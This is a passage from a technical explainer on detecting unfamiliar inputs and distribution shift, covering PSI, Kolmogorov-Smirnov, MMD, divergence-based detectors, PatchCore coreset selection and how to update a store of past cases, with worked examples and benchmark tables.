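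The gain came almost entirely from the news articles. Mahalanobis distance already caught nearly all the chats and Reddit posts, which differ from BBC news in obvious ways, but it missed 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles, while AP-OOD missed 13%. AP-OOD helped less when it used the embeddings of the generated summaries. Its average miss rate there was 16.26%, and Deep SVDD missed fewer articles in one of the news collections. In English-to-French translation, the lowest miss rate fell only from 77.08% to 70.37%.

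Averaging is not always so harmful. Barkley and colleagues averaged the token embeddings of Qwen3 language models, without retraining them, and fitted a single Gaussian. On CLINC150, a test made up of short requests to a digital assistant, some outside the tasks it supports, the AUROC was 0.791 with BERT, an older language model, and 0.903 with a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters. The best BERT detector with retraining had reached 0.821. The larger model did not help in a second test, which treated film-review sentences as familiar and text from other sources as unfamiliar. There BERT scored 0.965 and the same Qwen3 model 0.951. Hofmann and colleagues used the same kind of detector as their Mahalanobis baseline, and its AUROC on CNN and Daily Mail articles was only 0.69. Averaging may lose less information from a short request than from a long news article, but the two studies used different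 language models as well as different texts, so their results can't show whether length explains the difference.

A language model computes embeddings of the prompt before it writes anything, so a detector can reject an unfamiliar request before the model starts its answer. Barkley and colleagues demonstrated this with ReSCOPED, which added about 5 milliseconds on one graphics card. They also updated the score after every token by averaging all the embeddings so far. The first few scores were unstable because an average over two or three tokens captures little of the whole request. In their example, the score of a familiar request started high and fell below the threshold as more words arrived, so a system that acted on the first words would have rejected it.

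## How is a batch of inputs compared with the past?

A batch can reveal a change that no single input shows, such as the earlier shift from half daylight frames to nine-tenths. If nothing has changed, a batch of ten frames will include nine or more daylight frames about once in a hundred times, and a batch of 100 will almost never include 90. (These odds treat the frames as independent, which frames from one drive are not.)

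Engineers have to estimate the divergence from samples. Two batches from the same road rarely contain exactly the same share of daylight frames, so an estimate based on those shares is nearly always above zero, even when nothing has changed. To interpret the estimate, engineers need to know how large it gets by chance.

### Population stability index

Banks have compared batches this way for years. A credit scorecard estimates the probability that a customer will default, and the bank may wait a year to learn whether the estimates were right. In the meantime, as du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023), in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*, explain, it checks whether current customers still resemble those it used to build the scorecard. The most widely used measure is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts an attribute such as income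 into bins and compares each bin's share of the old customers, p_i, with its share of the current ones, q_i:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=\sum_i (q_i-p_i)\ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

This is the KL divergence from old to new plus the KL divergence from new to old, so the order of the two no longer matters. Take four bins that each held 25% of the old customers and now hold 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%:

$$\mathrm{PSI}=0.15\ln\frac{0.40}{0.25}+3\times(-0.05)\ln\frac{0.20}{0.25}\approx 0.071+0.033=0.104$$

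Whether 0.104 is large depends on the number of customers. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, give the chance behaviour of PSI when nothing has changed, and derive the same for related measures. With B bins, n old cases and m new ones, PSI averages about

$$(B-1)\left(\frac{1}{m}+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

and follows a scaled chi-squared distribution. With four bins and 100 cases on each side, the average is 0.06, and about one unchanged batch in six exceeds 0.104. With 1,000 on each side the average is 0.006, and 0.104 would practically never occur by chance. Many banks compare PSI with fixed cut-offs regardless of sample size, a practice that the section on thresholds examines.

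*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single bin can dominate the PSI total. A small bin that grows from 0.1% to 3% of customers adds 0.099, nearly as much as the whole change in the example. If a bin is empty in only one of the two distributions, PSI is infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. If the store contains only cars and a tenth of this week's obstacles are bicycles, PSI is infinite but the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.036.

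The Jensen-Shannon test also flags changes less often. With 200 cases on each side, Karasan and Hekimoğlu found that it caught 27% of simulated changes, against 32% for tests based on PSI or KL. Part of that gap probably arises because the PSI and KL tests exceeded the intended false alarm rate of 5%. At this sample size, they raised false alarms on up to 6.1% and 7.1% of unchanged batches, respectively.

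### Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic

PSI depends on where the analyst draws the bins, but the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic needs no bins. It compares the share of old cases at or below each value of the attribute with the share of new cases at or below it, and equals the largest gap between the two. If the four bins in the example run from low income to high, the running totals are 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% for the old cases and 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% for the new ones. The largest gap between these totals is 15 percentage points. The values must have a natural order, which rules out attributes such as whether a customer applied online or by phone.

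With enough data, the test detects changes too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, half of 100,000 old customers are men, compared with 50.5% of 100,000 new ones. Chance alone would produce so large a gap in only 0.15% of batches, so the test rejects the hypothesis that nothing has changed. Yet the PSI of the same change is only 0.0001. Someone still has to decide whether a statistically significant difference is big enough to matter.

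An embedding contains many numbers, so engineers run one Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each. A thousand tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would produce about 50 false alarms on every unchanged batch. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each test has a false alarm rate of 0.005%.

Testing each number in the embeddings separately misses changes in how the numbers combine. Suppose half the stored embeddings are at (1, 1) and half at (−1, −1), while half the new ones are at (1, −1) and half at (−1, 1). No new embedding matches a stored one, but in both sets each number is 1 half the time and −1 half the time, so both Kolmogorov-Smirnov gaps are zero.

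### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It starts from a measure of similarity between two points, usually the Gaussian bump k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖²/σ), which is 1 for identical points and falls towards 0 as they move apart. If x and x′ are independent draws from the old source, and y and y′ from the new one, then

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)$$

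The first two terms are the average similarity within each source, and the last is twice the average similarity between them. If the sources are the same, the terms cancel. In the example with (1, 1) and (−1, −1), with σ = 4, two old points are either identical or at a squared distance of 8, so their average similarity is (1 + e⁻²)/2 = 0.568. The new points have the same average. An old point and a new one are always at a squared distance of 4, so their similarity is e⁻¹ = 0.368. The squared MMD is therefore 0.568 + 0.568 − 0.736 = 0.40, which clearly shows the change that the separate tests missed.

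Engineers use a permutation test to find out how large MMD gets by chance. They pool the old and new cases, split them at random into two groups and recompute MMD, repeating this many times. If the original value exceeds 95% of the recomputed ones, they raise an alarm.

MMD's drawback is that it takes a lot of computation, since it needs the similarity of every pair of inputs. A store the size of ImageNet has over 800 billion pairs. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022) limited MMD to 1,000 stored images when they tested it on ImageNet in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*.

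### A classifier that tells old from new

Another approach is to train a classifier to guess whether an input is old or new. If the two sources are identical, it can do no better than a coin toss. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, used the following steps:

1. Split the old cases in half, and do the same with the new ones.
2. Train a classifier on one half of each to separate old from new.
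3. Measure its accuracy on the other halves.
4. Raise an alarm if the accuracy differs from 50% by more than chance allows. With 100 held-out inputs, for instance, chance produces 59 or more right answers less than 5% of the time.

The classifier also ranks the new inputs by how confident it is that they are new, so an engineer can inspect those at the top. Rabanser and colleagues ran their tests on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Its official training and test halves should come from one source, but the tests raised an alarm. Many of the top-ranked images were sixes, which lean slightly to the right in the training half and are more open and better centred in the test half. This difference is real but doesn't make a network worse at recognising the digits.

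### How many inputs does a batch need?

Rabanser and colleagues also compared these tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered the new images in about ten ways, including adding noise, rotating them and removing one category, and counted how often each test detected the change at an intended false alarm rate of 5%. Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests worked best on the probabilities an ordinary image classifier assigns to its categories. MMD worked best on embeddings from an untrained network that compresses the image.

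| Test | 10 new images | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 19% | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| MMD | 20% | 43% | 61% | not run |
| Old-or-new classifier | 1% | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The classifier is weak on small batches because it has to learn the difference from half of each batch. Results also vary widely around the averages. Faint noise mostly went undetected even with 10,000 images. In batches of 100, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests detected the alteration 64% of the time when it affected every image and 25% of the time when it affected one image in ten. A few odd inputs have little effect on a batch test, so it can't replace checking inputs one at a time.

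Averaging single-input scores is also no substitute for a batch test. Bar-Shalom and colleagues used ImageNet as the familiar source and altered or replaced the images in a window. For a ResNet-50 classifier, the AUROC of the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests rose from 0.61 with 10 images to 0.87 with 50 and 1.00 with 1,000. Comparing the network's average confidence on the window with its average on the stored images barely reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 1,000 images. One likely reason is that the average can stay the same while the spread changes.

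Their own method keeps more of the confidence distribution. It sets ten confidence levels from the stored cases and counts how many inputs in the window pass each one. With 50 images, it had an AUROC above 0.90 on all three networks they tested. At run time, it needs only the ten levels and their expected pass rates. With a simulated store of a million images, one check took less than a thousandth of a second, compared with 95 seconds for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.

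### A model in place of the store

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan, August 2026) also compares a batch with the past, but uses a model of the past cases instead of the cases themselves. The model is a probabilistic circuit, a network that takes simple distributions, each covering one attribute, and combines them by multiplication and weighted averaging. The last node gives the probability of a complete input, and each earlier node gives the probability of part of it, such as a person's age or their age and occupation together.

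Most earlier detectors based on circuits use only the circuit's final number. The new method records the probabilities at many nodes, averages each node's probability over the batch, and takes the Euclidean distance between these averages and the ones the circuit predicts. The predicted averages and their chance variation can be computed exactly from the circuit, so the threshold requires no stored cases. The distance is a pseudo-metric, so two different distributions can be at distance zero, which happens when they have the same average at every recorded node.

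The main experiments used five collections of tabular data, such as census records and sensor readings from a motor. One class was familiar, for example people earning up to $50,000, and another was unfamiliar. The table shows how often real familiar data raised false alarms and how often unfamiliar data was detected. The intended false alarm rate was 5%.

| Batch size | False alarms, circuit distance | False alarms, MMD | Detections, circuit distance | Detections, MMD |
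|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 6.5% | 7.1% | 71.6% | 68.1% |
| 50 | 7.6% | 9.6% | 93.2% | 89.2% |
| 100 | 8.6% | 16.6% | 98.7% | 97.9% |
| 200 | 10.3% | 36.2% | 100% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 17.8% | 80.7% | 100% | 100% |

Both tests are useless with one input but catch nearly everything with 100. The detection rates for small batches are uncertain, because another table in the same paper, apparently for the same choice of nodes, lists 37% at a batch size of 10 and 92% at 100.

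False alarms rise with batch size because the circuit is an imperfect model of the familiar data. Chance variation in the squared distance shrinks in proportion to the batch size, but the modelling error stays the same and eventually becomes detectable. MMD has the same problem here because Bhumika K and colleagues gave it reference cases sampled from the circuit. When the batches also came from the circuit, MMD raised false alarms about 5% of the time at almost every size. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about MMD with a store of real past cases, which would not contain the circuit's errors. On full-resolution MNIST images, which the circuit models badly, the new method had a false alarm rate of 82% at a batch size of 1,000.

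The node-by-node differences also help locate a change. When the familiar digit was 0 and the batch contained 8s, the nodes that differed most covered the centre of the image, where an 8 has a stroke and a 0 doesn't.

### Which inputs make the batch different?

An alarm on a batch of 1,000 frames does not tell the engineer which frames to look at. Garg, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *In- or Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dual Divergence Estimation*, estimate the KL divergence in a way that gives each input its own share of the total. They use a formula that Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan published in 1975. Let f be any function that assigns a number to each input. Then

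$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f(x)]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[e^{f(x)}\bigr]$$

To see why, multiply the old probability of each input by e^{f(x)} and rescale so that the total is one again. Call the result the tilted distribution. Writing out the definitions gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{old})-\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[e^{f}]\Bigr)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{new}\,\|\,\text{tilted})$$

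and a KL divergence is never negative. The gap closes when the tilted distribution equals the new one, which happens when f(x) is the logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, plus any constant. So a search for the f that makes the right-hand side of the inequality as large as possible finds the divergence and, along the way, a log-ratio for every input.

In the example where daylight frames rose from half of the mixture to nine-tenths, the best f is ln(0.9/0.5) = 0.59 for a daylight frame and ln(0.1/0.5) = −1.61 for a night frame. Its average over the new mixture is 0.37, and the formula's second term is zero, so the result is the same 0.37 nats calculated earlier.

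Both terms are averages, which samples can approximate. With stored cases s_1, …, s_N and a batch x_1, …, x_M, the estimate is

$$\hat D=\max_f\left[\frac1M\sum_{j}f(x_j)-\ln\Bigl(\frac1N\sum_{i}e^{f(s_i)}\Bigr)\right]$$

Garg and colleagues use a small neural network as f, which takes an input's embedding and outputs one number. Training raises that number for the batch and lowers it for the stored cases, and a few hundred updates are enough. Each input in the batch then contributes f(x_j)/M to the first term.

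A positive contribution doesn't make an input unfamiliar. Every daylight frame in the example has one, because daylight frames are now more common than before. Garg and colleagues therefore flag an input only if its value exceeds

$$L=\ln\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{f(s_i)}$$

The log-sum-exp L is a smoothed version of the highest value of f among the stored cases. If f is the exact log-ratio, the average of e^f over the old source is one, so L is about ln N. For f to exceed L, an input then has to be more than about N times as common in the new source as in the old. Such inputs make up less than about 1/N of the old source, so a store of N cases should contain, on average, fewer than about one of them.

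Garg and colleagues prove that the flagged inputs, taken as a batch of their own, have an estimated divergence above ln N from the store. The proof is short. Every flagged input has a value above L, so their average value, f̄, is above L too. The logarithm in the estimate equals L − ln N, because dividing the sum by N subtracts ln N from its logarithm. The estimate for the flagged inputs is therefore at least

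$$\bar f-(L-\ln N)>\ln N$$

and choosing a better f for this smaller batch can only raise it. For a store of 1.28 million images, ln N is about 14 nats.

The proof does not require f to be good. If a network has memorised the data and outputs 0 for every stored case and 100 for every input in the batch, then L is ln N, the method flags the whole batch, and the estimated divergence is 100 nats. This happens even if the batch came from the same source as the store and the true divergence is zero.

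*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) shows that this problem is not specific to neural networks. Without assumptions about the distributions, no method can use N samples of the old source to certify, with high confidence, a divergence greater than ln N. Suppose one old case in N actually comes from the new source. The true divergence is then at most ln N, because no input is more than N times as common in the new source as in the old. But a sample of N old cases has at least a one-in-four chance of containing none of these cases, and then it looks exactly like a sample from a source that never produces them. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) states the same limit for when both sources are known only from samples, as they are here.

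So N stored cases are not enough to confirm the values that Garg and colleagues' theorem guarantees. A very high estimate is evidence that the store contains nothing like the flagged inputs, but the old source could still produce such inputs once in every few million cases.

### Testing the 4% miss rate

Garg and colleagues used ImageNet as the store and 51 other image collections, from chest X-rays to chess pieces, as unfamiliar batches. Using embeddings from a WideResNet-101 classifier, they reported an average miss rate of 4% at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The best competing method, ReAct, which caps unusually large activations in the network, missed 18%, and nearest-neighbour search missed 72%. These were strong results for 2023, but several features of the test favoured the new method.

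The 4% comes from a lower cut, the highest value of f among the stored cases. The log-sum-exp cut missed 8%. With the lower cut, the theorem guarantees much less, because the same proof shows only that the estimated divergence is above zero.

More importantly, the method fits a new function to each batch, and each batch in the main test consisted entirely of unfamiliar images from one collection. The network only had to learn what chest X-rays have in common. The rivals scored each image without seeing the others. Further experiments in the paper and its supplement make the task harder in various ways:

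| Setting | Average miss rate |
|---|---|
| Main test | 4% |
| Small batches (median 28 images), padded with 600 others | 5% |
| 3,000 familiar images mixed into each batch | 10% |
| Function fitted beforehand to distorted ImageNet images | 12% |
| 1,000 stored images | 15% |
| 100 stored images | 31% |
| Embeddings from a vision transformer, ViT-L-16 | 33% |

The function fitted beforehand gives the fairest comparison with the rivals, because it was not trained on the batch it scores. Its average miss rate is still lower than ReAct's 18%, but it missed 82% of a collection of textures, where the best rival missed 12%. Mixing in familiar images also hurt most on the more natural photographs. On SUN, a collection of scenes, the miss rate rose from 18% to 37%, while the best rival missed 12%. That comparison is slightly unfair to the method, because only 1% of the familiar images in that batch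 set off false alarms. On the vision transformer, the method of Garg and colleagues still did better than its rivals, most of which missed nearly everything in most collections.

The false alarm rate depends on training time. After a few hundred updates, the network flagged almost no familiar images. After thousands, it began to separate even similar images, as the memorising network does, and flagged familiar ones too. Garg and colleagues trained the network for longer to reach the standard 5% rate, but moved the threshold for the other methods. An engineer who wanted 1% false alarms would have to adjust the training.

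The figure for nearest-neighbour search is odd. It missed an average of about 70% on four collections for which Sun and colleagues had reported 54.68% with an ordinary network. It did even worse on very easy collections, missing all the captchas (the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots) and 94% of the brand logos, while most other methods missed none of either. A detector that assigned scores at random would miss 95%, so the captchas must have been closer to the store than nearly all familiar images were.

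Short embeddings may explain this, but this is a guess, and the difference in networks may also have contributed. Plain images such as captchas and logos tend to produce short embeddings, which can cause errors in nearest-neighbour search unless it scales all embeddings to equal length. If Garg and colleagues ran the search on unscaled embeddings, or on a layer where distance is less informative, they would get a result much like the one they reported. Either way, the 72% is weak evidence against nearest-neighbour search.

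### Finding past cases that resemble the present

The same calculation can also find past cases that are similar to the current batch. After a market crash, a forecasting model trained on the previous five years may be out of date, and the weeks since the crash provide too little data to train a new one. But some older episodes may resemble the present, and the model could learn from those.

Garg and colleagues treat the recent cases as the store and the whole history as the batch, and fit f as before. They then sort all the cases into equal-width bins by their value of f, discard every bin without a recent case, and select past cases from the rest. If they draw from each bin in proportion to its number of recent cases, the estimated divergence between the selected cases and the recent ones is at most roughly the width of a bin. With very narrow bins, they select only near-copies of recent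 cases, which add little, but with wide bins they also select cases that are too unlike the recent ones.

They tested this on 50 series of heart recordings and on the prices of about 1,000 US stocks, taken every five minutes for a year. A model used the last 100 changes in a series to predict whether the next change would be larger than average. To train it, they added selected cases from the series' own past and from the other series. Their selection gave better predictions than eleven alternatives, including random selection and using no past data, on almost all the heart recordings and on all 100 stocks for which they reported results. The advantage was large for the heart recordings and modest for the stocks.

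## What should be stored, and when should the store change?

Suppose a system has handled a million past cases and has an embedding of 1,000 numbers for each. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up 4 gigabytes. Engineers could keep all of them, a random 1%, or 1% chosen to represent the rest. Or they could keep only the class means and a covariance matrix, which the Mahalanobis distance requires. The table assumes 100 classes.

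| Store | Memory | Multiplications to build it | Multiplications per new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case | 4 GB | none | 1 billion |
| Random 1% | 40 MB | none | 10 million |
| Representative 1% | 40 MB | 10 trillion | 10 million |
| Class means and covariance | 4.4 MB | 1 trillion | 1.1 million |

Measured times differ less than this. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran several detectors on five image collections, with ImageNet as the familiar source, in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Nearest-neighbour search through every stored embedding took 258 seconds, while two detectors that store only summaries took 54 and 75 seconds. These totals probably include work common to all the detectors, such as running the network.

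A random sample takes little computation to draw, but it can leave out rare cases. If 100 of the million cases show snow, a 1% sample contains one of them on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none. A car with no snow cases in its store would treat snow as unfamiliar even though it had driven in snow 100 times.

### How PatchCore selects representative cases

*Towards Total Recall in Industrial Anomaly Detection* (Roth, Pemula and colleagues, 2021) describes PatchCore, a detector for finding defective products using only photographs of good ones. Like the patch-based detector described earlier, it stores an embedding of every patch, so the store grows quickly. In a typical set-up, one photograph yields 784 patches and 250 photographs yield about 200,000. A new photograph's score is roughly the largest distance from any of its patches to the nearest stored patch, so one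 scratched patch is enough to raise an alarm.

PatchCore then reduces the store to a coreset, a small subset that stands in for the whole. The aim is to leave no patch far from a selected one. If M is the full set of patches and S is the selected set, PatchCore tries to make this distance as small as possible:

$$r=\max_{m\in M}\;\min_{s\in S}\|m-s\|$$

Finding the best possible S would take too long, so PatchCore builds it greedily:

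1. Select a first patch.
2. For every patch in M, find the distance to the nearest selected patch.
3. Select the patch for which this distance is largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S reaches the intended size.

Suppose the stored embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the store has room for three. Starting from 0, the method selects 10 and then 3, which leaves every case within 1 of a selected one. A random choice of three would leave out 10 40% of the time.

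Selecting 10,000 of a million embeddings takes 10,000 rounds of a million distances each, which accounts for the 10 trillion multiplications in the table. If the store always keeps 1% of past cases, doubling the number of cases quadruples the work. *LUMIN* (2026) points out that this quadratic growth makes the method slow on large collections. PatchCore reduces the computation by shortening the embeddings during selection with a random projection, which roughly preserves distances. It still has to gather all the patches before selecting any, so *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026) describes a way to build the store within a fixed amount of memory.

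Roth and colleagues tested PatchCore on MVTec AD, which contains photographs of 15 kinds of products and materials, such as toothbrushes, screws and leather.

| Patches kept | AUROC | Errors on 1,725 test images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.991 | not reported | 0.60 s |
| 25% | 0.991 | 42 | not reported |
| 10% | 0.990 | 47 | 0.22 s |
| 1% | 0.990 | 49 | 0.17 s |

The error counts use the threshold that worked best on the test images, so a factory should expect more errors. Still, discarding 99% of the patches hardly affected performance. Photographs of the same product contain many near-duplicates, and the tests used fewer than 30% of the patches in the full store, compared with nearly 95% of those in the 1% store. A driving system described in a later section likewise cut about 2,000 images to 141, and work on robots has found that variety of experience matters more than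 quantity.

Random selection lowers the AUROC more. Figures in *SoftPatch* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) imply an AUROC of about 0.91 when a random 1% of the patches is kept. Roth and colleagues also tried keeping every patch and using a faster, approximate search. The AUROC fell to 0.980, and the search was still slower than an exact search of the 1% store.

The scoring rule has to suit the way the stored patches were chosen. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction*, Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari (2026) also kept 1% of the patches, but their average AUROC was only 0.934. Roth and colleagues achieved 0.996 with three networks and larger images, and Abbas and colleagues attribute the gap to their own leaner set-up. But Roth and colleagues reached 0.990 with one network and images of about the same size. Much of the gap may come from the scoring, because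 Abbas and colleagues averaged the distances to the nine nearest stored patches instead of using only the nearest. Greedy selection spreads the stored patches out, so a rare but good patch may have one close match and eight distant ones.

### Unnoticed defects in the store

Greedy selection picks a patch because it is unlike the others. That patch may show a rare but acceptable variation or an unnoticed defect. If the case at 10 in the earlier example is a faulty part that someone filed as good, the method keeps it, and later parts with the same fault get a score of zero.

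Chae, Wang and Qin (2026), in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection*, measured this effect on MVTec AD and a similar collection, VisA. They added images of defective products until these made up about 5% of the training images, then built stores with 1% of the patches. The share of defect patches was 16 to 41 times as high in stores built by greedy selection as in the full set. At the upper end, the store kept about 41% of all defect patches. With random selection, the share stayed roughly the same as in the full set.

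Selecting typical patches also largely avoids the problem. When Chae and colleagues grouped the patches into clusters and kept the patch nearest each centre, defects' share of the kept patches was at most 1.44 times their share of the full set. *PaAno* (2026), a detector for time series, uses a similar approach but stores the cluster centres themselves. However, a rare acceptable case may share a cluster with many common ones and be left out of the store.

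Stored defects do more harm when the same defects recur. Jiang and colleagues added defective images amounting to 10% of PatchCore's training set. When the test images showed other defects, the AUROC fell by only 0.008, to 0.984. When the test included the same defective images, it fell by 0.309, to 0.683. In that second test, the AUROC fell by 0.015 with a random 1% store. It fell by 0.151 for a detector that fits a Gaussian at each image position, a smaller drop than PatchCore's because a few bad patches influence an average less than a nearest match. The test is severe, since a recurring defect in a factory would not match the stored one exactly. But ordinary training data can also contain defects. Jiang and colleagues found small scratches in many of the supposedly good training images for one product in BTAD, another public collection.

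SoftPatch tries to keep defects out of the store by removing the 15% of patches that look most out of place before it selects the coreset. A patch looks out of place if its surroundings in the embedding space are much emptier than those of its neighbours. SoftPatch also stores a weight for each remaining patch, so that a match with a suspicious patch counts as more distant. Its AUROC was 0.982 even when defects from the training images recurred in the test images.

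However, this kind of cleaning also removes rare good cases. *TailedCore* (2025) reports that when a few products have only a handful of training images, SoftPatch's filter discards most of those products' patches. Chae and colleagues found a related trade-off when they scored each training image by how well patches from other images could reproduce it, and built the store from the better half. This removed almost all the defect patches and improved the detector's average precision in locating defects by 0.4 to 4.3 percentage points. But keeping the best 80% of images worked better than keeping 50% in all 12 comparisons, even though the 80% store contained more defect patches in 11 of them. Discarding half of a set of clean images lowered precision by 0.9 points.

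### Extreme values in stored embeddings

Even a correctly labelled case can distort distances if its embedding contains extreme values. Liu and colleagues found that such values were, on average, closer to those of unfamiliar images resembling the familiar ones than to those of familiar images. Their remedy, Feature Bank Enhancement, limits the stored values without deleting any cases. For each position j in the embedding, it computes the average μ_j of the stored values and a cut-off d_j, chosen so that a set percentage of them lie within d_j of the average. It then moves every value beyond the cut-off back to it:

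$$z^*_{ij}=\min\bigl(\max(z_{ij},\,\mu_j-d_j),\,\mu_j+d_j\bigr)$$

Suppose the average is 0, the cut-off is 2, and one stored case has a value of 5. A familiar input at 0.5 is 4.5 away from that case, while an unfamiliar input at 4 is only 1 away. After the stored value is moved to the cut-off of 2, the familiar input is 1.5 away and the unfamiliar one is 2 away, so the unfamiliar input is now farther away, as it should be. The method leaves the new inputs unchanged.

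Liu and colleagues combined this with Nearest Neighbor Guidance, using ImageNet as the familiar data, and the average miss rate fell from 27.88% to 25.29%. (Miss rates in this section are at 5% false alarms.) The change added about three seconds to a run of more than four minutes. On textures, the miss rate fell from 24.73% to 20.43%, but plain nearest-neighbour search missed only 15.57%. The gain was also small for a detector based on Mahalanobis distance.

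The method can make familiar inputs with extreme values look stranger. In the example, a familiar input at 5 used to match the stored case exactly and is now 3 away from it. The percentage therefore needs tuning, and in the experiments, setting it too low or too high made detection worse.

### Updating the store with a person's help

A fixed store goes out of date. On a production line, a new version of a component, different lighting or a recalibrated camera can make good products look unfamiliar. Adding every new input to the store would stop these false alarms, but it would also add inputs that show real faults.

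Adding only the inputs that raise no alarm doesn't solve this. Suppose a bearing's readings move by 0.1 a day as it wears out, and the alarm threshold is a distance of 1. With a fixed store, the system raises an alarm after about ten days. If it adds each accepted reading to the store, each new reading is only 0.1 from the one stored the day before, so it never raises an alarm.

Abbas and colleagues instead have an inspector check the images that the system gets wrong. If the inspector says a flagged product is good, the system adds patches from its image to the PatchCore store, without retraining the network. Their experiments used the correct labels in place of an inspector. Each store started with ten photographs of a product, and the corrections improved detection significantly in 12 of the 15 MVTec AD categories. For metal nuts, the AUROC rose from 0.677 to 0.927, compared with 0.900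 for an uncorrected store built from 220 photographs.

When the store already covered a product well, adding good patches could do harm. An extra stored case can only reduce an input's distance to the store, whether the product is good or defective. Starting from full stores, the corrections clearly helped in four categories, but the average AUROC fell in six others. Abbas and colleagues then added only patches that were farther from the store than a typical good patch, which removed the harm in five of the six.

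In the categories that were getting worse, accuracy on reviewed images kept rising because the store now contained patches from those images. The decline was visible only in accuracy on images that had never entered the store.

Deleting stored cases worked worse than adding them. When the system missed a defect, Abbas and colleagues removed the stored patches closest to the part of the image that set the image's score. In a trial on toothbrushes, this lowered the AUROC from 0.811 to about 0.55, little better than chance. The store held only 470 patches, so each deletion made many good patches look unfamiliar too.

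The simulated inspector never made a mistake, but a real one might approve a defective product, and the system would then add the defect to the store. Abbas and colleagues expect such errors to do the most harm when the store is small.

### Adding new classes automatically

Some systems update themselves without a person's help. In *incDFM*, Rios, Ahuja and colleagues consider a system that receives unlabelled batches, each mixing known classes with one new class. For each known class, the system stores the main directions in which the embeddings vary. An input's score is how much of its embedding the best-fitting class's directions cannot reproduce.

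A single threshold would either select too few of the new inputs or include many old ones. incDFM selects them gradually:

1. Select the small share of the batch that fits the known classes worst.
2. Fit a provisional model of the new class to the selected inputs.
3. Divide each remaining input's misfit with the known classes by its misfit with the provisional class.
4. Select the inputs with the highest ratios, refit the provisional model, and repeat.

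The method stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if a comparison with held-out familiar inputs suggests that no unfamiliar ones remain. It then stores the new class as familiar. On CIFAR-10, with classes introduced one at a time, its average AUROC was 0.982, compared with 0.740 for the same model with a single threshold.

Mistakes carry over from one update to the next. If the system adds birds to its model of a new aeroplane class, it becomes less accurate at identifying what else is new. Rios and colleagues measured this effect by correcting the selections before each update. The AUROC of the single-threshold method rose from 0.740 to 0.830, while incDFM's stayed at 0.982, so incDFM's early selections must have been nearly always right.

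That result depends on favourable conditions. Every batch contained a new class, at least a fifth of the inputs belonged to it, and the known classes did not change. The first round always selects something, so a batch with no new class could still produce a spurious one. The method also has no information about which new classes are acceptable, so it will store a recurring fault as familiar.

Separating new classes from known ones can also be much harder than in these tests. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection In Unsupervised Continual Learning*, He and Zhu used a classifier's confidence instead of stored cases to identify new classes in CIFAR-100. Their best method had a miss rate of about 80%. A system that updated itself from those results would assign most images of new classes to known classes.

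### Storing suspected unfamiliar inputs

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, leave the store of familiar cases unchanged during use and add a second store, a fixed-length queue, for suspected unfamiliar inputs. The system measures each new input's cosine similarity to the familiar store. If the new input is less similar to that store than the queue's most familiar-looking member is, it replaces that member. The unfamiliarity score is the input's similarity to the queue minus its similarity to the familiar store.

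At first the system has received no unfamiliar inputs, so Yang and colleagues start the queue with small crops of training images that the classifier cannot easily recognise, such as pieces of background. They also keep only the half of the familiar cases that the classifier recognises most confidently. PatchCore does nearly the opposite, favouring unusual cases. Storing fewer familiar cases and computing similarities faster cut the scoring time on one benchmark from 30 seconds to 10.

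The queue helps most with inputs that are very different from the familiar ones. The table compares miss rates with those of ordinary nearest-neighbour search.

| Familiar source | Far inputs, k-NN | Far inputs, OODD | Near inputs, k-NN | Near inputs, OODD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 24.3% | 17.4% | 34.0% | 36.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.7% | 24.7% | 61.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet-200 | 27.3% | 20.9% | 60.2% | 53.7% |
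| ImageNet-1K | 34.1% | 27.6% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

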